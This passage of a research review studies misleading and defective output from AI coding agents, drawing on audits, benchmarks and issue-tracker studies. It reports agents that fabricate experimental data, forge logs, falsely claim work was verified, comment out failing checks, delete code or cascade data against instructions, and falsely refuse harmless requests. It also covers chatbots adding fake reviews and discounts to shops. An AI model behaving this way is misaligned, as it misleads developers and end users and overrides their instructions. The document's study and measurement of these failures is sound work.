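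None of this shows how human raters behave, which is what Parris's hypothesis is about. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a site where people compare programs by two models after seeing them run. They argue that people often misjudge code they have only read, and that running it makes the better program more obvious. A rater who sees the programs run would presumably vote against a visible crash but might not notice a plausible wrong number. This guess is reasonable, but testing it directly would require comparing votes on crashes with votes on quiet failures.

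*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) provides the best evidence for the second premise. In a pilot study, people tended to judge programs with two or three simple tests. To imitate these checks, the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter coding model for passing the two simplest tests on each problem. Ten students then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

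After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. The students approved 47.9% of the wrong programs, up from 29.6% before training. The wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer obvious mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. When the researchers rewarded the model for passing the full set of tests instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often.

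This shows that training on a weak check can produce faulty code that looks better to people. But Wen and colleagues did not count swallowed exceptions, and their reward was an automatic stand-in for human judgement. The model and its puzzle-like tasks also differ greatly from today's coding agents and their work. The result makes the second premise more plausible but does not test the habit that concerns Parris.

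A strong alternative to the third premise is that models imitate the code they learned from. People swallow exceptions too. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists improper exception handling among the typical problems of human-written Java, whereas AI-generated Java tended to have simpler faults such as unused code. Tutorials may also influence models, since their writers often keep error handling short to make examples easier to follow.

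To support the hypothesis, Parris cites a study of failed tests in AI-written pull requests, in which 62.6% of the failures were runtime errors and 37.4% were compile errors. Parris considers this consistent with code that hides failure, but that is hard to reconcile with the runtime errors, which are visible failures.

Companies' instructions to their own models are slightly more informative. In the starter prompt in its *Codex Prompting Guide*, OpenAI tells its coding models not to add broad exception handlers or "success-shaped fallbacks", and to pass errors on instead of suppressing them. OpenAI presumably included this instruction because the models sometimes did these things. That fits Parris's observation, but it would fit equally well if the habit came from imitation.

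Parris describes an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers would give a model the same structured programming tasks before and after training on human feedback, then count the hidden failures in each set. If imitation causes these failures, they should already appear before that training, whereas if feedback causes them, the rate should rise afterward. Current models are also trained with automatic tests, so the experiment would need to separate the two stages to attribute a rise to human feedback.

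### When the scanner and a language model disagree

Parris also asked a language model, MiniMax-M2, to run the same audit on parts of the largest enterprise system. It reported far fewer problems than the scanner:

| Code | Language-model findings | Scanner findings |
|---|---|---|
| `startup.py` | 0 | 29 |
| `deliberation.py` | 0 | 26 |
| `critic_infrastructure.py` | 6 | 34 |
| API (58 files) | 6 | 250 |
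| Runtime engine (28 files) | 5 | 222 |
| Whole system (1,124 files) | 0 | 3,297 |

The 44 to 1 gap in the paper's abstract matches only the runtime engine (222 to 5). The whole system's code was too long for the prompt, so the model received only part of it. Parris therefore considers the single-file results the most reliable.

Part of the gap seems to come from how each method counts. The scanner counts every place that breaks a rule, whereas Parris asked the model for a result on each check. In `critic_infrastructure.py`, the scanner had 34 findings and the model had 6, but the gap was smaller when counted by check. The scanner failed the file on seven checks, and the model agreed on five of them.

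This explanation doesn't fit the other two files. The scanner failed them on 15 checks in total, and the model passed them on all 15. Parris concludes that the model suppresses failures when it reviews code, just as AI systems supposedly do when they write it. If so, the scanner's findings are real defects and the model missed them.

But false alarms from the scanner would produce the same numbers. For example, `startup.py` may catch errors so that an optional feature can fail without stopping the whole program. A reviewer who understood this would pass the file, but the scanner would still flag its error handlers. Parris advises having a person review every finding before changing the code.

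To settle the matter, people would have to judge the findings without knowing which method produced them. Parris reports no human-labelled sample, not even for the 29 findings in `startup.py`, which an experienced developer could probably review in a few hours. Until someone does this, the gap shows only that the two methods disagree. Without labels, the ratio of 1.80 in the matched comparison could also be too high or too low, if false alarms are more common in one group than the other.

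### General-purpose scanning

Most scanners look for a much wider range of problems than AIRA does. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used scanners on 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit sign that one of five AI assistants had helped write it. To avoid blaming the assistant for existing faults, the researchers scanned the code before and after each commit and counted only new problems on lines the commit had changed.

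They found 484,366 problems and sorted them into three types:

- **Code smells** (89.3%), which make code harder to understand or maintain.
- **Correctness issues** (6.0%), which can make the program fail, such as a variable that nobody has defined.
- **Security issues** (4.7%), such as unsafe handling of file paths.

None of these types covers misleading output, which affects how swallowed exceptions are classified. Broad exception handling was the most common problem, with 41,374 cases. In one of them, Claude Code wrote a handler for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, that silently ignored any failure to load a page's data. Liu and colleagues note that this makes errors harder to detect, but they classify it as a code smell, alongside unused variables. AIRA checks for the same pattern because it can hide a failure.

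It would be wrong to move all 41,374 cases into a misleading class, because a broad handler might display a truthful message such as "Could not load the file". The scanners' rules identify only the form of the handler, so someone would still have to work out what the user sees when it runs.

Liu and colleagues checked some of their results by hand. Two of them independently reviewed 99 problems chosen at random from those the scanners had flagged, agreeing with a kappa of 0.85, and their final labels confirmed 85.9% as real. They also report that the method found 100% of the real problems, but because the sample contained only flagged problems, this figure is true by construction and doesn't measure how many defects the scanners missed.

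Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any problem, but those commits introduced an average of about 17 each. A few commits with many problems can therefore have a large effect on the totals, as the single TypeScript file did in Parris's pilot. The AI-assisted commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748), but they added more correctness and security issues than they removed. At the time of the study, 22.7% of the problems the researchers could trace were still in the projects.

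These figures include no comparison with human-written code because Liu and colleagues doubted that they could find commits that were reliably free of AI. Using paired functions, Improta and colleagues found that human-written Python produced more warnings than code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek's model, but fewer than code from Qwen.

### A practitioner's catalogue

The *AI Code Audit Taxonomy*, a more practical online guide for people who review AI-written Python, describes 24 defect patterns, including swallowed exceptions, missing time limits on network requests and tests that check too little. Each entry has an example, clues for finding the defect and a description of harmless code that looks similar. The guide attributes most of the patterns to imitation of common code and to models' focus on nearby lines, and does not use Parris's idea about rewards.

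The guide includes a pattern only if there is concrete evidence that AI-written and human-written code differ in how often it occurs or what form it takes. A plausible explanation alone is not enough. The guide grades the evidence for each pattern as reproduced (independently verified), observed (taken from real projects), reported (documented by someone else) or analogical (predicted from an already confirmed mechanism).

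The last grade seems to conflict with the rule, since predicting a difference from a mechanism is not evidence that the difference exists. Much of the evidence is also 75 examples from projects that use AI, which show that agents write such code but not that people write it less often. The guide is therefore more useful as a list of things to look for than as a source of estimates of how often they occur.

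One of its broader observations does concern misleading output. In at least nine of the patterns, a code comment justifies a defensive choice by citing a constraint that doesn't exist. The program's users never see the comment, but a developer who trusts it may leave the faulty code in place. A scanner that checks only a program's syntax tree would miss these comments, because most parsers discard them.

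## Inspecting finished applications and their results

Someone who inspects a finished application uses it as a user would, instead of scanning its source code, and compares what happens with what should have happened. Any difference they find could also affect a real user, whatever the code looks like. The inspector still needs an oracle, and learns only about the screens and inputs they try.

### Twenty-three failures in four small apps

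Vir and colleagues carried out an inspection of this kind before building FlowCheck. They had three coding systems build the same four web applications:

- a scheduler for workshop speakers
- a task board, which later became a whiteboard
- a shop with promotional codes and limited-edition items
- an image gallery with favourites and albums

The systems were two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V3, and Lovable, a commercial vibe-coding service. Each application went through four scripted stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a change to an existing feature. This produced 48 versions, which the researchers checked by hand against expectations they had written before any code existed. Someone who writes the expectations afterwards may be tempted to accept whatever the app does as intended.

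They found 23 distinct failures, including at least one in every application and from every system, and grouped them into five categories. The table gives one example from each category, with its class under the working definition.

| Category | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-level correctness | Clicking a small picture in the gallery opens a different picture | Broken |
| Dropped constraints | A task can jump from "not started" to "finished", which an earlier prompt had forbidden | Missing |
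| Missing implied functionality | Dropping a card on the archive area does not archive it | Missing and misleading |
| Breaking changes | Cards stop showing their status once the task board becomes a whiteboard | Missing |
| Incomplete persistence | The gallery saves favourites by position, so after a reload they can point to other pictures | Broken |

The archive area was labelled "Move a card here to set aside", but dropping a card there never archived it. As with the "Export" button that did nothing, the function was missing and the label was misleading. A separate button did archive cards, so a rater who treats all card archiving as one feature would call it broken instead of missing.

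None of the other four examples is misleading. When the gallery opens the wrong picture, the only false implication is the general one that its output is correct, and the user can see the error at once. Vir and colleagues' examples of surface-level correctness failures are also ordinary wrong results, although their definition, output that does not match what it claims to represent, sounds like misleading output. A clearer case appears in one of the public records they examined of other people's vibe-coding sessions. An agent built a game that displayed "loading" forever because the result it was waiting for never reached the screen. The game was missing, and the message falsely implied that it would appear.

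Vir and colleagues don't report how many failures fall into each category. They also chose the applications and wrote the change requests themselves. Some requests, such as turning a task board into a whiteboard, seem likely to cause problems. The 23 failures are examples of what can go wrong in such apps and can't be used to estimate how often failures occur.

### From an expectation to a check

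Clicking through 48 versions by hand takes a long time, and someone has to repeat it after every change. FlowCheck is meant to replace part of this work with an automatic check.

Suppose someone has an app for booking holiday homes and expects the total cost to update whenever they click "Book". They open the app inside FlowCheck, click on the button and then on the total, and so fill in a template: "When I take [action], these update: [component]". FlowCheck turns this into the same kind of formula as in the promo-code example:

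P(w(totalCost) | A(bookBtn)) = 1

The code behind the button might look like this simplified version of one of the faults in the researchers' tests:

```javascript
function book() {
  const guests = Number(guestInput.value);
  if (guests <= 4) {
    totalCost.innerText = price(guests);
  }
}
```

FlowCheck then checks the code in three steps, without running the app:

1. It finds the function attached to the button, here `book`.
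2. It searches for at least one path through the function that writes to the total. There is one, for bookings of up to four guests.
3. It searches for a path that ends without writing to the total. There is one here too, for five or more guests, so the check fails.

A person who tested this app with two guests would see the right total and miss the defect. Manual inspection is poor at finding defects on rare paths because the inspector has to think of the unusual case first. FlowCheck covers every branch in the function, including those no one has thought to test.

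Users can add conditions. If they name the inputs that the total should depend on, FlowCheck also traces where the written value comes from. If they expect a change to survive a reload, it checks that the click saves something and that the app reads it back when the page opens. The image gallery would probably pass this check because it saves and reloads its favourites. But it saves the wrong thing, so the user would also have to state that each favourite should come from the picture and not from its position.

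### Thirty injected faults

To test FlowCheck, Vir and colleagues had Claude Code build four more apps, modelled on Amazon, Twitter, Airbnb and Slack. They wrote 14 to 21 expectations for each app. Then they guided an agent to add seven or eight subtle faults to a copy of each app, which broke about half of the expectations. FlowCheck found all 30 faults and raised no false alarms.

The researchers gave the same damaged code to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro, with three prompts of increasing detail. The best result was 26 of 30, from Claude with the most detailed prompt, and most results were far lower. The models usually detected faults confined to a few lines of code, such as a wrong fixed value. They often missed faults that affected only one branch, like the one in `book`, or that arose between two functions. In the Amazon copy, for example, applying a promotional code reset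 a stored order summary to zero and the checkout later read that summary, but neither function looks wrong on its own.

This comparison favours FlowCheck. Every injected fault broke an expectation that FlowCheck already had, whereas the models received at most a list of features and a checklist of edge cases. The researchers also ran each combination of model and prompt only once, so a second run might have given different numbers. The perfect score is good evidence that the tool translates expectations into checks correctly, but it is weak evidence of how many defects the tool would find in an ordinary app, where somebody must first think of the right expectation.

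Only 11 of the 23 natural failures fit FlowCheck's language well enough for a full check. The rest include failures in dragging and swiping, which programmers can implement in too many ways for the tool to recognise, and problems that appear only when the program runs. The tool also cannot fully check apps made with frameworks such as React, which build the page as the program runs. Vir and colleagues have not yet tested FlowCheck with vibe coders, so nobody knows whether users would state the expectations that matter.

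Some of the models' misses are also debatable. In the Amazon copy, the button for marking a laptop as a favourite did nothing for customers on the "enterprise" tier. One model noticed this but dismissed it because the code fixed the tier at "free". Vir and colleagues count this as explaining away a real fault. But if the model read the code correctly, no user of that version could encounter the fault, though it would appear as soon as someone added enterprise accounts.

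### An app builder that reported its code as verified

Two case studies from late 2026 followed a single app through repeated manual inspection. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how a primary-school teacher with no programming background used Google AI Studio, an online app builder, to create a Romanian-language database of school trips. Google AI Studio took about seven minutes to build the app, which then took more than 24 hours to test.

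According to the builder's summary, the app would enforce strict rules for dates of birth. It enforced them only in the pop-up calendar, so a tester could type in any date, including one in the future. The app also advertised backups in Microsoft Access format but could produce them only in another format, so this defect counts as both missing functionality and misleading output. In two result tables, the headings were shifted one column to the left, so real values appeared under the wrong headings.

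The testers then sent the builder a list of bugs. In the follow-up, *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026), the builder, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, replied that it had implemented and verified everything. The new version produced Access backups, but Access could not open them, and typed dates still got past the rules. After the next round of repairs, the builder again described its work as verified, but the testers found that one exported script used the wrong name for a data file. The app passed only after the third such message, except for a copying feature that the testers decided they could do without. By then the testers had spent more than 56 hours on the app, and the builder about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

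One of the most serious problems was that deleting a county would also delete its towns, schools, classes and trips, which could remove hundreds of rows from seven other tables. The builder had set up the database this way without being asked, and its first two summaries did not mention it. Nothing on the screen showed the problem, so a user would have discovered it only by deleting a county. The testers noticed it because one of them, a computer engineer, read the exported database script.

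### Shops that work and still mislead

An online shop can display its products, take orders and do everything else its owner asked while showing customers false information. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) studied how easily ChatGPT produces such pages. They asked people recruited online to build either a product page or a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up for a fictional shoe company. Participants used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model after a number of requests. They then asked it for two revisions to sell more of the company's own shoe or win more subscribers.

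Krauß and colleagues required participants' requests to be neutral, so they rejected any session in which a participant named a design element such as a button, asked for a specific change such as enlarging something, or used words like "force". They kept 20 of the 50 sessions, ten for each type of page, and compared the first version of each page with the third. They looked for deceptive designs, which are interface features that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make.

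Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no misleading features. All 20 final versions contained at least one, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. ChatGPT's additions included invented discounts, customer reviews, low-stock warnings and limited-time offers. It gave only one caution, saying that a pre-ticked newsletter box "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions".

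Many deceptive designs are not misleading output in the sense used here. A large, brightly coloured "Buy now" button may push customers towards a purchase without stating anything false. An invented review is misleading output because it implies that a real customer wrote it. In the final versions, 57 of the 101 deceptive designs belong to types that normally assert a fact, such as a discount, a review, a deadline or a stock level. The other 44 include prominent buttons, pre-ticked boxes and forced registration.

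Even those 57 misled no shoppers, because the shop did not exist and the pages never went live. ChatGPT had no real reviews to use, so any review on the page had to be invented. A careful developer might treat such text as a placeholder and replace it, and one of ChatGPT's replies suggested using actual customer feedback if there was any. But the page itself carried no such notice, so a shop that published it unchanged would mislead its customers. Some developers might well do that, since 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied with their pages, and only four objected to the fake reviews or the pressure on customers when the researchers asked about morality. This is weak evidence of what they would publish, because people may care less about a fictional shop than about a real one.

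Krauß and colleagues also entered the prompts from five of the sessions into two other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced two to six deceptive designs per page, and Gemini 1.5 Flash produced zero to two. Gemini sometimes described changes without making them, which probably lowered its count.

### A larger audit of shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, applied the same idea without human participants. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3 for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search panel, a shopping cart and a form for cancelling a membership. Each model built each part six times with no stated priority, six times with rules that put business goals first and six times with rules that put users first. Four people with a background in interaction design checked the resulting 1,080 components by hand.

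The annotators found at least one deceptive design in 603 components (55.8%). All 72 banners for current deals had one, compared with 5.6% of search panels. Compared with the neutral prompt, business rules raised the share by 15.8 percentage points, while user-centred rules lowered it by 5.8 points. The annotators disagreed a lot at first, so they rewrote their guidelines. Their final agreement averaged 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several labels per case.

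Not all of the 55.8% of components with deceptive designs had misleading output. In 226 cases, the deceptive design was the use of colour to provoke an emotion, such as a red button meant to create urgency, which makes no false claim. Other cases belong under missing functionality. Eight shopping carts gave customers no way to remove an item, and some cancellation forms let members pause their membership but not cancel it. In 24 cases, mostly product lists, a high rating appeared without the number of reviews. Whether this misleads customers depends on how many reviews they would assume there were.

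Each model had to explain its design, and the annotators also used these explanations to decide whether a feature was manipulative. The same red button could therefore count as deceptive if the model wrote that red creates urgency and as harmless if it did not. This makes sense for a study of design strategies, but shoppers never see the explanation, and a model's account of its choices may not match what produced them. A classification based on what the output communicates to its audience should consider only the page.

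Neither study had human designers build the same pages, so neither can show whether AI-built shops are more deceptive than those built by people. The rates also depend heavily on what the AI was asked to build. A sample with more search panels and fewer deal banners would have given a much lower figure.

### Invented data in agents' research

A scientific paper written by an agent is also a result of software. The agent writes code, runs it and reports the numbers, and readers assume the numbers came from the experiment the paper describes. When the code fails, some agents make up the missing data.

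Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 open-ended research tasks from machine-learning workshops for *MLR-Bench*. For the experiments, they gave ten of these tasks to Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of a real run. The paper's often-repeated figure of 80% comes from these ten tasks and this one model from early 2025.

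The execution logs show that when the program crashed or lacked some component, the agent tended to make up plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when the instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate anything. In one paper, a human reviewer spotted the problem from the text alone, because a method that picks answers at random scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The language models that served as judges could also read the code and logs, and they found more cases than the human reviewers did. Readers often can't tell from the finished paper where its data came from, because a well-chosen invented number looks like any other.

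*PRBench* (2026) later describes the same pattern in physics, where agents tried to reproduce published results. In several tasks, they wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow code, and then filled the output files with fixed values, hand-fitted curves or rough approximations. The files would have passed a format check, but in one task the data was wrong by orders of magnitude.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports similar behaviour from agents that work with Earth-science data. After a failed download, some agents generated random numbers and stored them under names that suggested the output of a climate or weather model. The project now has a static check that stops any program containing this pattern, and it has since caught real cases. Agents had also invented lookup tables that cited real datasets. The check would presumably miss these tables because their values are fixed,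 not random, so the project also banned synthetic substitutes altogether. A tool that cannot reach its source must now return an explicit failure that names what is missing, which amounts to requiring failure truthfulness.

An agent can also invent only part of its data. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies, by an agent running MiniMax-M3. The agent needed figures for weight gain from a paper whose tables were images. Its web tool returned a message saying that it could not read the tables and would not make up the numbers. The agent then estimated the figures from an assumed baseline and used them to calculate effect sizes with confidence intervals and p-values, which suggest a precision that the invented inputs cannot support. A comment in the code called the step a reconstruction, but someone who read only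 the findings would not learn about it.

The same study calls invented results rare among the failures it examined, which is hard to reconcile with the eight out of ten in *MLR-Bench*. Newer models may fabricate less, but the two studies also differ in tasks and definitions. This case, for instance, is a borderline example of the study's category because some of the figures were real.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

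*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger benchmark, suggests that misreported results may be a bigger problem than outright invention. Nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science, and a language model checked the integrity of the 135 resulting papers. Only 21 passed. Of the 114 that failed, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done; many did both. All 15 of Claude Opus 5's papers failed, whereas only four of GPT-6 Astra's did, none of them because of contradictory numbers.

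In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand through the agent's files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

Suppose a paper reports 91% accuracy for a new method, but in the files that figure is the result for the older method used for comparison. Under the working definition, this is misleading output because the value does not come from its claimed source, as with the slipped headings in the school-trips app. An invented 91% would also be misleading output, but it would call for a rule against made-up data, whereas the mislabeled result calls for better record-keeping.

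An automatic search of the agent's files for each number in these papers accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the files. It certified 85 claims, and human annotators agreed with 78 of them. However, the checker certifies only about a quarter of all claims, and annotators could trace more than half of the rest, so a missing certificate is a reason to look further but not evidence that the number is wrong.

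The benchmark's overall failure rate is less certain than the individual mismatches. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions, and it passed twice as many as the original judge did. Both judges ranked the companies behind the agents in the same order, though 30 papers are too few to confirm that ranking.

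## Defects reported by developers

Developers' complaints come from ordinary work on real projects, whereas researchers who inspect an application choose the application and what to try in it. Many coding tools have a public issue tracker where users report bugs and request features, and researchers can search thousands of these reports at once.

Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 such issues for cases in which a coding agent did unintended harm while carrying out a harmless request. In one case, a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up cloud services for a 35 MB development dataset. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month and gave no warning. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30. The database presumably worked, so a functional test would not have caught the problem.

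### From 16,586 issues to 547 incidents

The filtering had three stages:

1. Al Hasan and Biswas began with 19 systems and dropped six agent frameworks, including OpenHands and Aider, because their trackers mostly contained interface bugs, local setup errors and similar problems. The other 13 projects supplied the 16,586 issues.
2. Three language models voted on each issue, and the majority kept 789 of them, or 4.8%.
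3. The first author and two annotators read those 789 and kept 547. They removed setup errors, feature requests framed as safety concerns, and functional bugs without operational impact.

In the third stage, people read the 789 issues that the models had kept and rejected 242 as wrongly kept. They didn't read the discarded issues, so how often the models wrongly discarded one is unknown. If 1% of the 15,797 discarded issues described a genuine incident, the study missed about 158 incidents, which is more than a quarter of its final total. Al Hasan and Biswas say they preferred precision to completeness and may have missed poorly documented incidents.

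"Confirmed" here means only that the annotators confirmed that a report described a safety failure. Public reports rarely include a log of what the agent did, so the annotators usually could not tell whether a developer had misremembered a session or left out an instruction.

### Several labels per incident

The first author built the taxonomy by listing failures from published research, then revising the list by open coding 118 issues. The taxonomy has 33 types of risk in seven groups, and an incident can have several labels. The most common label is violating an explicit instruction (221 incidents, 40.4%), followed by destructive operations such as deleting files (134 incidents, 24.5%).

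The two annotators trained with the first author on 100 issues. They then labelled sets of 30 and 39 issues independently and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 and 1.00 against the first author's labels. All three then labelled the remaining issues independently. When two disagreed, the third led a discussion until all three agreed.

These scores are very high, but the sets were small. Even perfect agreement on 39 issues is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 7%. The rarer types are a bigger problem because, if the 69 issues resembled the whole collection, they contained about 11 cases of deception, seven of fabrication and six of false assurance, which are few cases for testing whether people can tell the three apart. Al Hasan and Biswas don't explain how they calculated kappa for issues with several labels, although the standard formula assumes exactly one label per issue.

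The scores show that two people could learn to apply the first author's categories, but not that someone working only from the written definitions would choose the same labels.

### Deception, fabrication and false assurance

Most of the incidents closest to misleading output are in a group called trust and transparency, which has four types:

| Type | Incidents | Papers | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
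| Deception | 86 | 0 | Claims to have done or investigated something, with no evidence that it did |
| Fabrication | 53 | 0 | Forges evidence, such as a terminal log, to make a task look complete |
| False assurance | 50 | 0 | Presents flawed, unsafe or unverified work so confidently that it discourages checking |
| False refusal | 12 | 0 | Treats a harmless request as a policy violation and blocks the work |

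An agent that says "I ran the tests and they passed" without having run them makes an unsupported claim, which is deception. If it also forges evidence, such as a test log, that is fabrication.

The main example of deception is the agent that changed a configuration file against instructions and then falsely reported restoring it. The agent also told the developer that `git diff`, a command that lists changes to the code, showed none. The developer could check this claim by running the command. Invented command output would have been harder to catch, because it would look like the proof a careful developer would ask for.

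In the fabrication example, a user told an agent to keep the existing design of a program's data collection code, but the agent rewrote it and the new code crashed. The agent then invented a history of saved changes that put the blame elsewhere. This fits the definition only loosely, because the forged history explained away a failure instead of making a task look complete.

In the example of false assurance, an agent described its code as ready for production when it contained 16 serious SQL injection vulnerabilities. These let an attacker send commands to the database through an ordinary input, such as a search box.

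Al Hasan and Biswas do not infer intent from these reports, although some include confessions. After the invented history was discovered, the agent wrote that it had tried to blame the user instead of admitting its mistake. Such a confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the same model generated it after the user had complained.

### How the three types compare with misleading output

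None of the three types exactly matches the working definition of deception, which requires only that a claim has no support. A true claim could therefore count as deception, for example if an agent ran the tests as it said but left no record, but it would not count as misleading output, which has to be false.

False assurance depends partly on tone. "Ready for production" was a false, specific claim about what the code could do. An agent that confidently presents a faulty function without making a specific claim falsely implies only that the code works. The working definition excludes that general implication.

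The three types also mainly cover what an agent tells the developer. The taxonomy has no type for a finished program that shows its users a false message, such as "Discount applied!" next to an unchanged total. Fabrication comes closest because its definition includes forged data fields, which could end up on a user's screen.

However, some misleading output falls outside the group. Al Hasan and Biswas put a type called inconsistency, with 34 incidents, under behavioural alignment. It covers explanations that contradict the code and documentation that describes something the code doesn't do. In their example, an agent excused a skipped step by saying it had relied on "visual scanning", an ability it did not have. This false claim about a capability is clearly misleading output.

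Another type in that group, evasive repair, covers 13 incidents in which an agent hid a failure instead of fixing it. One agent got rid of an error by commenting out the code that checked the data and leaving a note to finish it later. Under the working definition, the missing check is missing functionality. The incident would also count as misleading output if the agent reported that it had fixed the error.

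### Why the counts cannot be added

The labels for deception, fabrication and false assurance total 189. Al Hasan and Biswas refer to "189 incidents" in their discussion, but a single session can add three labels to the total if an agent claims to have run a test, forges the log and declares the code ready for release.

The three labels cover between 86 and 189 separate incidents, or 16% to 35% of the 547 incidents. The total is 86 if every incident of the other two types also involved deception, and 189 if no incident has more than one of the three labels. The published totals don't narrow this range.

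In the same study, Al Hasan and Biswas also recorded what the agent did during each kind of task, using the names "deception" and "fabrication" as in their taxonomy. They counted 60 cases of fabrication during bug fixing alone, although the taxonomy has only 53 in total, and 133 cases of deception across bug fixing and explanation tasks, compared with 86 in the taxonomy. The two sets of figures must follow different counting rules, so it is safer not to combine them.

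### Why the study gives no ratio of misleading to broken software

The study's counts don't necessarily mean that agents make false claims far more often than they misuse functions. It has 86 cases of deception, but only nine of API misuse, which means calling a real function wrongly, and ten of calls to functions that don't exist. Earlier studies of code that failed its tests found many such programming errors.

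The numbers are low because Al Hasan and Biswas removed functional bugs without operational impact. They would normally exclude a rounding error in a report, but might keep a false claim to have fixed it. This filter is reasonable in a study of safety, but it removes much of the broken software needed to calculate a ratio. Missing functionality has a similar problem. In 18 incidents, users lost a feature that had worked before, but a feature that an agent never built would rarely look like a safety incident.

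Many of the incidents are also not software defects. One user reported that an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code, but that harm came from what the agent did during the session. The expensive database was a poor choice of service, and any program that used it may have worked correctly.

Two studies can collect completely different defects from similar reports if they filter them differently. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) searched the trackers of the coding tools Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI for engineering defects in the tools themselves. Al Hasan and Biswas dropped six frameworks because of problems of this kind. Neither collection shows what share of the complaints on a tracker are about such defects.

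### No papers on deception

Al Hasan and Biswas compared the incidents with 185 research papers. They started with 68,816 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and language models to reduce these to 462, and kept 148 after reading them. They found another 37 by following citations from those papers. None of the 185 was labelled as deception, fabrication or false assurance, while ten dealt with copyright violation, which appeared in only one incident.

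This suggests that researchers who study AI-written code paid much more attention to what the code contains than to what agents report about their work. Some research on false reports existed, though. Four of the papers received the label "inconsistency", which includes misleading documentation, and the search excluded papers that weren't primarily about generating code. MLR-Bench documented invented experimental results in 2025, but its agents were writing research papers. Al Hasan and Biswas mention that researchers have studied unfaithful self-reports in language models more broadly.

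The two columns also have different units. One well-designed paper can examine thousands of programs, while an incident is a single bad experience. Al Hasan and Biswas accept that the two frequencies are not directly comparable. A count of zero papers beside 86 incidents shows a gap in one body of research.

### Practitioners' accounts and public complaints

Other researchers ask developers directly or read what they write elsewhere. Their categories are often too broad to separate misleading output from broken code. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, has a single category for incorrect, fabricated and irrelevant output. A wrong calculation and an invented function would both fall into it. The category has a count of 20, compared with 23 for code that overlooks the project's requirements.

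Selection bias is most obvious when researchers search for a complaint by name. According to The Decoder's *Study maps developer frustration over AI slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 developer posts that used the term "AI slop", a dismissive name for low-quality AI output. They found 15 themes, including five about the burden of reviewing such work and five about declining quality. Someone who is happy with AI-written code has little reason to use the phrase, so the posts are evidence of what critics object to, but not of how common their view is.

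### Which defects enter the record

Issue trackers have a similar problem, though it is less obvious. A defect enters the record only if someone notices it and then takes the trouble to report it:

reports = defects × share noticed × share of noticed defects reported

Suppose agents produce 1,000 crashes and 1,000 false claims of success. Developers notice every crash but report only 2% of them, since most are routine, which gives 20 reports. They detect only 10% of the false claims but are angry enough to report 40% of those, which gives 40 reports. The tracker would then contain twice as many reports of false claims as of crashes, although both were equally common. If developers detected only 2% of the false claims, they would report only eight, fewer than half the number of crashes reported.

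These invented figures show that the bias can go in either direction. Misleading defects are harder to notice than crashes and probably more annoying once noticed. Nobody can calculate the number of defects from the reports without knowing both shares.

Developers may also discover defects late. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer described an "insidious" pull request in which an AI had fixed the problem, but with a fault that the team noticed only after merging the change. The expensive database went unnoticed for six months and was discovered only because of the bill, so a misleading defect that costs nobody money may never be reported.

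Someone who notices a defect must also connect it with the AI before reporting it to the makers of the coding tool. If an online shop loses an order because AI-written code swallowed an exception, the customer will probably complain to the shop, and the shop may blame its internet connection. Neither is likely to write to the toolmakers, whose issue tracker is used mostly by developers who work with the tool. This is probably one reason the 547 incidents include many false reports to developers but have no category for false messages to a program's users.

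The annotators rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as high or critical. Severe incidents are more likely to reach a tracker than mild ones, so this percentage applies only to reported failures. Over 65% of the incidents arose in bug fixing or in setup and configuration. Agents may handle these tasks badly, but people may also give them these tasks most often.

Popular tools are over-represented for the same reason. If one tool has ten times as many users as another and fails equally often, it will receive roughly ten times as many reports. All 19 issues that Al Hasan and Biswas cite come from Claude Code's tracker, and they attribute the concentration in a few tools to popularity and active trackers. Some of the other 12 projects could hardly have produced an incident, such as CodeBERT, an early model that analyses code and can't edit files. The study doesn't include Codex or Gemini CLI,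 so it can't show whether Claude Code is more or less reliable than its main competitors. It also lacks private companies' internal reports.

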